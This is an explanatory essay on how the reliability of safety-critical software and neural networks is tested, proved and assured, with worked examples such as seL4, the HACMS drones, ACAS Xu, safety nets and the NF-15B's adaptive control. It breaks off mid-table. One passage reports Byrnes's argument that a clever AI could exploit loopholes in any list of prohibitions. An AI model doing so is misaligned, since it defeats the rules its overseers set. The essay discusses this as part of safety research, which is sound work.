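Engineers can try to shorten testing by fixing each bug as they find it, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

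The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, then at one run per second the chance that two fail together during an hour is only about 10⁻⁸. If they don't fail independently, it could be as high as about 1%. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. There is probably even less reason to expect independent failures from neural networks trained on the same photographs.

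Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait drops to 1.3 years. That doesn't help with flight controls, which process 10 or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe about the future. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at

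t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will complete the next 10 without failure is 99%, but the chance that it will complete another 1,000 is only 50%. Reaching a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require observing a billion failure-free hours first.

Real test data also show diminishing returns. After 40 failures in a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times, because the common bugs had appeared early and the remaining ones were rare.

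Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can claim about software reliability depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and that it changes as technology improves. They reject some later writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Simulation and importance sampling

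Advances in computing since 1993 have made much longer tests practical. If 10,000 processors each simulate flight at 100 times real speed, they complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast emulators had eased the problem of test length. However, engineers must still trust the simulated environment and the test oracle, the program that decides whether each answer was correct. If the oracle overlooks one kind of wrong answer, 3 billion hours without a recorded failure provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs. In Boeing's tests of MCAS, the weak point was the simulated environment, which left out the alarms.

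Camera-based systems are harder to simulate because the simulator must produce realistic images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model of the images it would capture, for an aircraft taxiing along a runway and for a car's emergency braking. The paper checks the model against images held back from training. This is a sensible test of realism, but it covers only the conditions in those images.

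Importance sampling makes simulation more efficient by producing rare conditions on purpose and then correcting for their rarity. Suppose a drone crashes in half of its encounters with a violent downdraught, and it meets one in every million flights. Ordinary simulation would need about two million flights to produce one crash. Testers can instead put a downdraught into each of 1,000 flights, count perhaps 500 crashes, and multiply the crash rate by the real frequency of downdraughts:

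(500/1,000) × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per flight.

This saves a great deal of testing, but the testers must know how often downdraughts occur. If the drone will work near mountains, where it meets one every 10,000 flights, the estimate is 100 times too low. The testers must also think of every important condition. If a low sun blinds the camera and nobody simulated one, the estimate leaves out those crashes. Engineers can often work out which conditions are dangerous from a conventional controller's equations, but with a neural network they have much less information to work from.

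### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have a proof, a record of careful development or experience with similar products, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with test results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that assessors are 90% sure before testing that a controller meets its target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and it then runs for a million hours without failing. If a flawed controller would fail once in 100,000 hours, it would almost certainly have failed during the test, so their confidence rises above 99.999%. If a flawed controller would fail only once in 100 million hours, it would almost certainly have passed too, so their confidence rises only to 90.1%. How much the assessors learn from the test therefore depends on what they believe about flaws that nobody has seen.

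In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors deal with this by stating only the beliefs that their evidence supports, then calculating the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs. The method can also allow for doubts about the statistical model. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how assessors can include the possibility that their tests were not independent.

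Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that coarse operational data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it conservatively. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can block a planned manoeuvre. A log might record that the monitor was wrong four times in 50,000 decisions, but not whether it had blocked a safe manoeuvre or allowed a dangerous one. Better logs are difficult to produce because, once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

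The prior evidence is often thin. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method whose n products have all succeeded. With no earlier opinion about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. A regulator who wants near certainty would need a much longer record, which few methods have.

A more practical use of the Bayesian approach is to claim less at first. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of a deployment to a lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a short future period. The operator starts with a few vehicles and expands as the record grows. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) recommend a similar approach for military systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare it to training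 junior doctors. The system first performs its least risky task under supervision while recording what it would have done in riskier ones. Staging limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm, but it still requires that the system stay the same between stages or that engineers can justify any changes.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Discarding 300,000 hours of evidence after a one-line code correction seems wasteful. If engineers could show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, they could keep that evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite several methods for making this argument formally, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the conservative Bayesian approach to autonomous vehicles whose operating context has changed.

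All such arguments require a reason to believe that the change did no harm, and small doubts add up. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the original controller meets its target, and 99% sure each week that the latest update made nothing worse. In the worst case, their confidence in the current version falls to 85% after 10 updates and 43% after a year of weekly updates. New flying hours restore some confidence, but only slowly.

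Littlewood and Strigini are wary of assuming that a fix is harmless, because a bad one can add any amount of unreliability. They report that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make things worse as better. They advise keeping the parts of a system separate so that engineers can see what each change affects. That works for a conventional program with well-isolated modules, but retraining a neural network can alter every weight, which makes it much harder to argue that most of the old evidence still applies.

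### Validating a vision system in new conditions

A more direct approach is to measure whether the new conditions still match the old evidence. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, developed a way of doing this, partly with sponsorship from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their method has three steps:

1. They divide the space in which the system moves into small cells and measure how wrong its position estimates are in each one. This gives a model with a range of probabilities for each error instead of a single figure.
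2. A program called a model checker searches those ranges for the worst case and calculates the lowest chance that the system completes its task safely.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the errors there still fall within the ranges.

In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The experiment used 576 cells with 200 estimates in each. With 95% confidence in the model, the guaranteed chance of success ranged from 69% at the most distant starting point to 84% at the nearest.

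The vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 runs under the original conditions, so the guarantee was very cautious. The zero-failure bound also applies to these runs, which show only that the success rate is at least 99.47% at the stricter confidence level used in the experiment.

For the third step, Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the position estimates. The method gave a probability of 65% to 78% that the ranges still applied in the four unchanged environments, and zero in all ten altered ones. But the alterations were severe, with success rates between 2.5% and 51%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not say conclusively whether the resulting environments fell outside the model. Smaller shifts probably matter more in service, since operators may notice by themselves that a system has started failing half the time.

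The overall score is also the median across cells. Peper and colleagues chose it because the worst cell often had too little data for a stable result. But a median can look good even when a few rarely visited cells are badly wrong, and rare failures could well be in those cells.

In a second experiment, a neural network estimated a car's position from noisy images as the car tried to climb a hill. The guaranteed chance of success was at least 99.91%, though this was for starting points where the car was already near the top and moving at or close to full speed. That still allows up to about one failure in 1,100 attempts. The method is an advance in checking whether old evidence still applies, but so far it works on small problems and does not reach the low failure rates that aviation requires.

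### Why an enemy invalidates the measured rate

A measured failure rate depends on how often the system meets each situation. Those frequencies stay roughly stable in civil aviation, where hazards such as weather and birds occur regardless of the system's weaknesses, but an enemy can change them by choosing situations that exploit those weaknesses.

Suppose a vehicle detector misses one vehicle in 1,000 on a test range, and the vehicles it misses are the ones under striped camouflage nets. If the enemy learns this and covers all its vehicles with striped nets, the detector will miss almost all of them. The test measured the miss rate on the range accurately, but that rate was low because few vehicles there had striped nets. Testing on a million more images from the same range would have made the estimate more precise, but no better at predicting the miss rate against this enemy.

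Testers can play the enemy and search for such weaknesses. This is valuable, but it shows how hard a particular team found it to defeat the system, which is not a failure rate. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest moving away from static requirements and measuring how quickly an adversary can find new ways to exploit a system, compared with how quickly its owners can respond. In a simple model, the enemy needs E days to find a trick after each correction, and the owners need D days to counter it. The system is then exposed for a fraction

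D / (D + E)

of the time. If the enemy needs 60 days and the owners need 30, that is one third. If retesting stretches the response to 180 days, it is three quarters.

The statistical case for freezing a military system weakens when conditions in the field change. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, says AI models in the field are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. It calls for continual monitoring, retraining and retesting. Each retrained version starts with few flying hours of its own, but an older version's long record is a poor guide to its reliability once the enemy knows how to defeat it.

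## What mathematical proof can show about software and neural networks

A mathematical proof covers every input within its scope, so unlike a measured failure rate, it still holds when an enemy deliberately chooses rare inputs. For example, if engineers prove that no radio message can crash a drone's software, the proof covers hostile messages too. Researchers have proved results like this for several important handwritten programs. For neural networks, they have proved only simple properties of fairly small networks.

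### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can disrupt everything else on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of lower-level assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code always behaves as its specification requires. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

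They described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel must achieve. For example, a program that asks for memory must get a block that no other program is using. A second specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code itself. The researchers then proved that each level refines the one above it. Write R(s, σ) when state s of the code matches state σ of the specification. The proof shows that

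if R(s, σ) and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′).

If the code and the specification match at the start, they still match after any number of steps. The kernel therefore never crashes, enters an endless loop or follows a bad pointer. The model places no limits on what programs running on the kernel can do, so the proof covers malicious programs too.

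All of this depends on assumptions. In 2009 the researchers assumed the correctness of the compiler (which translates C into processor instructions), the assembly code, the hardware, the cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the proof to the translated instructions, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. The other assumptions remained. seL4's developers still test the kernel, partly to check the code that the proof assumes is correct.

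The specification could also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about, and that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on general tools that other projects could reuse. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 lines of C. The 11 person-years specific to seL4 therefore produced fewer than 700 verified lines per person-year. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take eight person-years in total, about twice the estimate for building one conventionally.

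Verifying the C code exposed mistakes that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects before the team began verification in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many of them could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. One new feature that combined existing requests took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove correct. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

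### Vehicles that the attack team could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to know whether these methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked on vehicles in pairs, an open one for research and a restricted one for applying the results. The aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. The ground vehicles were a research robot and a self-driving heavy transport truck, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

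*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that at the start of the programme, professional hackers spent six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The hackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

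The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language designed to prevent the memory errors that many attacks exploit. They proved that the software was free of such errors and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft.

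Proving such things about a whole aircraft in one step would be very difficult, so the engineers gave each component a contract. If a component's inputs meet certain assumptions, its outputs must meet certain guarantees. The decryption component might guarantee that it passes on only genuine commands, and the next component can then assume that its commands are genuine. A program checks whether the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole system (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). Engineers must still show that each of the smallest components meets its contract. They may do this by testing, so the argument for the whole aircraft can rest partly on tests.

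The attack team got another six weeks to try to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, again with the source code and design documents, and failed. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, reported the same outcome for Little Bird, according to a press account that Durusau reposted on his blog. DARPA reports that the tools have since moved into parts of government and industry.

Only part of Little Bird's software was verified. Its mission computer, which communicated with the ground, ran seL4, while its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer isolated the flight computer from the outside world. A small verified component can therefore protect a larger unverified one if every attack has to pass through the verified component.

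The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. It also allowed an authorised operator to send any command, including one that would crash the aircraft. An attacker who stole an operator's identity could do the same, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward defence against that. The software also could not stop an enemy from jamming the radio. None of the three properties proved for the quadcopter was about flying well, so it could have met all of them and still flown into an obstacle.

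### Conditions "not yet imagined"

Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, two former White House cybersecurity officials, cite the HACMS quadcopter in Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025). They argue that testing cannot cover every battlefield, but a proof guarantees that a system behaves as intended in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined".

The proof covers a malformed message even if nobody at DARPA imagined it, but the guarantee extends only to conditions that the mathematical model includes. Spectre, a processor weakness that became public in 2018, lets one program infer another's secrets from side effects of computations the processor starts before it is clear whether they are needed. A proof that assumes hardware without such side effects cannot show whether Spectre would work. A commenter on *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*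 lists Spectre, along with bit errors caused by cosmic rays, among the hardware problems that can undermine software proved correct.

The same difficulty arises in Rajan and Ring's own example, an air-defence system in the Taiwan Strait that has seconds to classify a missile while China corrupts its sensor data through an undiscovered flaw. If the flaw is a coding error, a proof could have ruled it out. But if China transmits false radar signals instead, the software may process them as specified and still give the wrong answer, much as Patriot's software did when it followed overly broad criteria. "As intended" in Rajan and Ring's claim can therefore only mean "as specified".

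They also extend the argument from HACMS, whose code was designed with proof in mind, to AI that learns and adapts. That is a much bigger step, because a neural network's behaviour depends on weights that nobody chose individually.

### Checking a neural network

A verification query for a neural network f has the form

for every input x in region R, the output f(x) satisfies P.

R might contain all sensor readings within certain limits, and P might require the commanded turn to be less than 30 degrees. A verifier tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample, which is an input in R for which P is false. It may run out of time before doing either.

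Suppose a tiny network helps a drone return to its path. Its input x is how many metres the drone has drifted to the right, with negative values for the left, and its output y is the speed of the correction in metres per second. It has two neurons of the common type called ReLU, which replace negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 for any drift between −1 and 1. The quickest method is to calculate bounds for one neuron at a time. Both h₁ and h₂ must lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the 1.5 limit. The bound is too loose because treating the neurons separately doesn't account for the fact that they can never both reach 1 at the same time.

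The solution is to split the region at x = 0. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is exactly 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is exactly 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is also at most 1. These two cases cover every possible drift, so a few lines of arithmetic prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2^300 cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. A good verifier can rule out most of these in large groups, but it is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

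Many proofs also treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof about exact numbers is therefore irrelevant to the real network. That seems too strong for a small network with a comfortable safety margin, because engineers can calculate an upper limit on the rounding error. The objection is more serious when the margin is thin.

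### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version about 180 times smaller exceeds two gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has only half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

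In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, the first solver of its kind built for deep neural networks. It postpones splitting a neuron into its two cases until it has to. Katz's team used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict. Reluplex was a major advance, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with network size.

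A property like this also covers only a single piece of advice, but the network gives new advice as the drone turns and the aircraft change position. Advice that looks sensible at each moment might alternate between left and right until the aircraft collide. In a closed-loop analysis, researchers also model the motion of the aircraft and check the whole encounter.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved in 2019 that simplified, open-source versions of ACAS Xu avoided collisions under the assumptions of their model. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found that aircraft guided by the early ACAS Xu networks, which other researchers had studied for years, could still collide even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight. The networks were prototypes, so this is not evidence that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe. It does show that a network can pass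 many checks on individual outputs and still fail at the task it was built for.

Verifiers have improved since Reluplex, but Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of methods for collision avoidance, which found that no existing tool was both complete and scalable. A complete tool can always prove or disprove a property if it has enough time. Incomplete tools tend to be faster, but they may fail to prove something that is true, as the first calculation for the two-neuron network did.

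### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, take a different approach. They accept that the network will make mistakes, find all of them and store the right answers separately. They call the result a safety net, and build it as follows:

1. They start with a table that gives the correct advice at every point on a grid of possible encounters.
2. They train a neural network to memorise the table.
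3. They run the network at every grid point and compare its advice with the table.
4. They store every point where the network is wrong, together with the correct advice.
5. In use, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point and looks for it among the stored exceptions. If it is there, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network.

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point. Step 3 is exhaustive testing, which is normally impossible but works here because there are few enough inputs to check them all. If engineers repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer, they also avoid the rounding problem.

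The researchers applied the method to the two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

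(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.) Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, while the real system updates its advice about once a second.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the four GiB or more that a table for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, would need, and report large savings. But the experiment is weaker evidence for the savings than for the guarantee. The simplified systems cover far fewer encounters. For example, the one that advises turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the best advice, with one byte per grid point, would also be smaller than the safety nets, at only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. The researchers expect that denser storage would reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but they warn that their sizes do not predict those of a full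 system.

The guarantee holds no matter how good the network is. A badly trained network produces a longer list of exceptions, and a useless one would need almost the whole table listed. This is a big advantage for certification because a reviewer doesn't have to understand the weights. However, the method needs a correct answer for every input. A collision-avoidance table provides these answers, but no such table could exist for camera images.

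Two gaps remain even for collision avoidance. First, the system rounds inputs that fall between grid points, so two nearly identical encounters on either side of a boundary may get different advice. Damour and colleagues avoided this in an earlier safety net, built in 2021, by proving agreement over 304,000 continuous boxes of inputs, though only for fixed speeds and for the moment of closest approach. Second, if the table's advice for some encounter is bad, the safety net will reproduce it exactly.

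### Properties that nobody can write down

Collision avoidance suits formal verification because engineers can state what they want. Write p(t) and q(t) for the positions of two aircraft at time t. The requirement might be

|p(t) − q(t)| ≥ 500 feet for every t ≥ 0,

for all starting positions and speeds within certain ranges, and all sensor errors below a certain size. People may disagree about whether 500 feet is enough, but not about what the statement means.

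Suppose the requirement is that a drone's camera must never label a civilian as a combatant. As with tanks, nobody can define combatants by patterns of pixels, and such a definition may not be possible. A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a hunter, and the laws of war protect a soldier who has surrendered. The same image could show any of them, so it may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

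Researchers who verify image networks usually prove something else. They take one image x and show that the label stays the same for every image x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where ε is a small change in brightness. Many of the problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, are of this kind. Such a proof is useful against an enemy who makes tiny changes to an image, but it does not show that the label is right. A network that mistakes a bus for a tank will pass if it makes the same mistake for every similar image. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and the drone will meet scenes that are not in any such neighbourhood.

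Engineers have more success when they specify what the rest of the system does with the label. They can require that the drone never release a weapon outside a marked area, whatever label the network outputs, and prove that the release software enforces this. The safety of people inside the area would still depend on the network's labels.

### The argument over provable safety

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, accepts that large networks are hard to verify and concludes that people should avoid deploying the most powerful ones directly. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes using neural networks to discover algorithms, then having AI rewrite them as ordinary software with a proof that the software meets a human-written specification. He argues that if a scientist found a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would have the scientist write the program and then verify it, rather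 than put the scientist on board to steer.

Tegmark's group has tried this on a toy problem. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He also suggests making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, without quantitative safety bounds.

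Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written verified software, but he doubts that it can replace neural networks at the tasks they do best. This looks like the main weakness of Tegmark's proposal for military use. Collision avoidance and missile guidance have compact mathematical descriptions, so extraction might work well for them, but nobody has extracted a short, exact program for recognising camouflaged vehicles. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to turn more of their knowledge into code, but success with addition is weak evidence for this.

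A proof of safety also needs equations for the system's surroundings, but Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about a proposal to require proof that each DNA sequence is safe for people before a machine makes it. He estimates that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

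Supporters of mathematical proof can reply that many proofs need only a few cautious limits. The altitude proof for a drone assumes that the wind stays below 30 knots and doesn't require anyone to predict every gust. Engineers can measure the wind and withdraw the guarantee when it exceeds that limit. This is a good argument for aircraft, whose speed and acceleration have known limits, but it doesn't help with DNA, because nobody knows a short list of limits that would make a sequence safe.

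Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, makes a similar distinction in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* between tasks that can be fully specified and tasks that can't. His former colleagues built a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as deliver a measurement at fixed intervals within a certain noise limit. But nobody could write down in advance what an AI should do each day while it founds and runs an innovative company, because its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

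Byrnes argues that even if we specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law, a clever system could exploit loopholes in the wording of any list of prohibitions. A system that obeyed the spirit of the list would avoid this, but then a long list adds nothing to the single rule "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will obey that rule either.

One commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks instead. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track when it will later drive fast in cold rain. The comparison applies well to an AI that plans whole campaigns, but less well to a collision-avoidance network, whose operating conditions engineers can describe and monitor. Byrnes still thinks AGI will badly need rigour, and that a useful specification would probably have to describe the system's motives instead of its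 actions.

### AI-written proofs

If AI can write proofs, formal verification could take much less human labour. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months to develop, while the proof work specific to the kernel took 11 person-years, so automating the proof would have removed most of the labour. It could also make verified software quicker to change, since re-verifying one feature took a person-year even though it was only a small part of the code.

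Tegmark reports that, in early results, AI's success rate at proving that code supplied by people met its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages used for verified software. He expected rapid improvement, and AI systems have advanced a great deal since, so these figures are probably too low now. However, the tasks were far smaller than verifying a kernel, so we cannot tell from these rates how much AI would save on a project like seL4.

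People can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one is hard. Tegmark says a checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. Such proofs are useful because AI-written code is often faulty. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) cites an older study in which more than 40% of the code from one AI assistant had security weaknesses. A proof of memory safety would rule out many such weaknesses, whoever wrote the code.

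People remain responsible for the specification. The National Academies note that requirements in everyday language are often imprecise, and that many engineers find formal ones difficult to write. Even experts make mistakes. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed one, and about half of these changes related to bugs. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, the two could match perfectly and the checker would accept them, even if neither was what the user wanted.

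Making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problem of verifying a large learned model. When AI cannot prove that ordinary software it has written works, it can rewrite the code until a proof succeeds. But a trained vision network's weights are already set, and the statement engineers want to prove may be false. If the network misses one person in 1,000, no AI can prove that it misses nobody. Retraining might reduce the misses, but engineers would still lack a precise specification of what counts as a person. AI could help them verify the code that runs the network, the radio link that carries its output and the software that decides whether to act on it.

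## How adaptive systems learn in operation

The tests and proofs described so far apply to systems that do not change after engineers check them, but an adaptive flight controller can change its own settings many times a second. The main reason to accept this is that a fixed controller works well only while the aircraft behaves roughly as its designers expected. In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber after its wings moved to a new sweep angle without the required fuel transfer. The control system could not handle the resulting change in stability.

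Conventional autopilots adjust to changes in speed and altitude by looking up settings in a table, which their designers calculate in advance for many combinations of the two. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count this as adaptive, because every setting exists before take-off. An adaptive controller works out new settings from its own performance, so it may cope with damage its designers did not anticipate.

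### The learning loop

On NASA's NF-15B, a small neural network worked alongside a conventional controller. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes a loop with these steps:

1. The pilot moves the stick.
2. A reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond.
3. The conventional controller uses simplified equations of the undamaged aircraft to decide how to move the control surfaces.
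4. Sensors measure the real response. The difference between this and the reference model's response is the error, and the conventional controller tries to correct it.
5. If the error is large enough, a learning rule changes the network's weights.
6. The network multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds the total to the command.

The loop repeats every 0.0125 seconds, or 80 times a second.

For roll, the reference model is

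τ dp/dt + p = Kδ,

where p is the roll rate, δ is the position of the stick, K sets how fast the aircraft should roll for a given stick movement, and τ sets how quickly it should reach that rate. If τ is 0.25 seconds, the aircraft should reach about 63% of the commanded roll rate in the first quarter of a second. If a damaged aircraft has reached only 30% by then, the missing 33% is the error.

The system uses direct adaptive control, which means it corrects errors without first diagnosing what has broken. An indirect controller estimates how the aircraft has changed and then calculates new settings from that estimate. The direct method does not need the estimate, but it will respond to any large error, including one that has nothing to do with damage.

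The learning rule for each weight W is

dW/dt = −G(UB + L|U|W),

where U is the error signal, B is the input that the weight multiplies, G sets the speed of learning and L sets the damping. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second pulls the weight back towards zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 0.05, L is 1, B is 2 and the error signal stays at −1. The weight starts at zero and initially grows by 0.1 per second, or 0.00125 per step. Damping halves the growth rate by the time the weight reaches 1 and stops the growth at 2. With a steady input, damping therefore limits the weight to B/L, however long the error lasts.

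The engineers further restrained the learning with hard limits on the size of each weight and with dead zones, which are ranges of error that trigger no learning. To choose the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failure and set each zone at 120% of the errors they saw, so a healthy aircraft should cause almost no learning.

### What the stability proof covers

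Engineers can prove some things about a controller like this without knowing what it will learn. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues cite a proof that the error and the weights in the NF-15B's design stay within bounds. The proof uses a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

Let x be the pitch rate of a damaged aircraft that amplifies its own motion by an unknown amount a. The pilot's command is r, and the reference model is

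dx_ref/dt = −k x_ref + r, with k > 0.

The controller has one weight W and applies the command r − kx − Wx, so that

dx/dt = −kx + r + (a − W)x.

If W equals a, the aircraft follows the reference model. Nobody knows a, so the controller learns by the rule dW/dt = gex, where e = x − x_ref is the error and g is the speed of learning. Now combine the error and the mistake in the weight into one quantity:

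V = e²/2 + (a − W)²/(2g).

When one works out how V changes, the terms containing the unknown a cancel, leaving

dV/dt = −ke².

This is never positive, so V cannot grow. The error and the weight therefore stay within limits that depend on their starting values, whatever the damage.

The proof does not show that the controller learns the right weight. If the aircraft flies steadily with no pitching motion, x is zero and learning stops, even if W is still wrong. The proof also assumes that the damage stays constant, the sensors are exact and commands take effect immediately. On the NF-15B, however, signals between the neural networks and the flight computer took four or five steps, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. An error can also stay within bounds while the aircraft swings too much for the pilot to hold formation.

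### The NF-15B flights

NASA simulated damage by changing how the NF-15B's controls behaved. The aircraft has canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that move automatically as the wing's angle to the oncoming air changes. Engineers multiplied this movement by a number that the crew could select in flight. A value of 1 is normal, while negative values reverse the movement and make the aircraft less stable in pitch.

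Pilots then moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and Bosworth calculated two safety margins from the response. The phase margin, measured in degrees of a cycle, is how much further the control response could lag before the aircraft became unstable. The gain margin, measured in decibels, is in this case how much weaker the response could become before that happened.

| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation | Gain margin without adaptation | Gain margin with adaptation |
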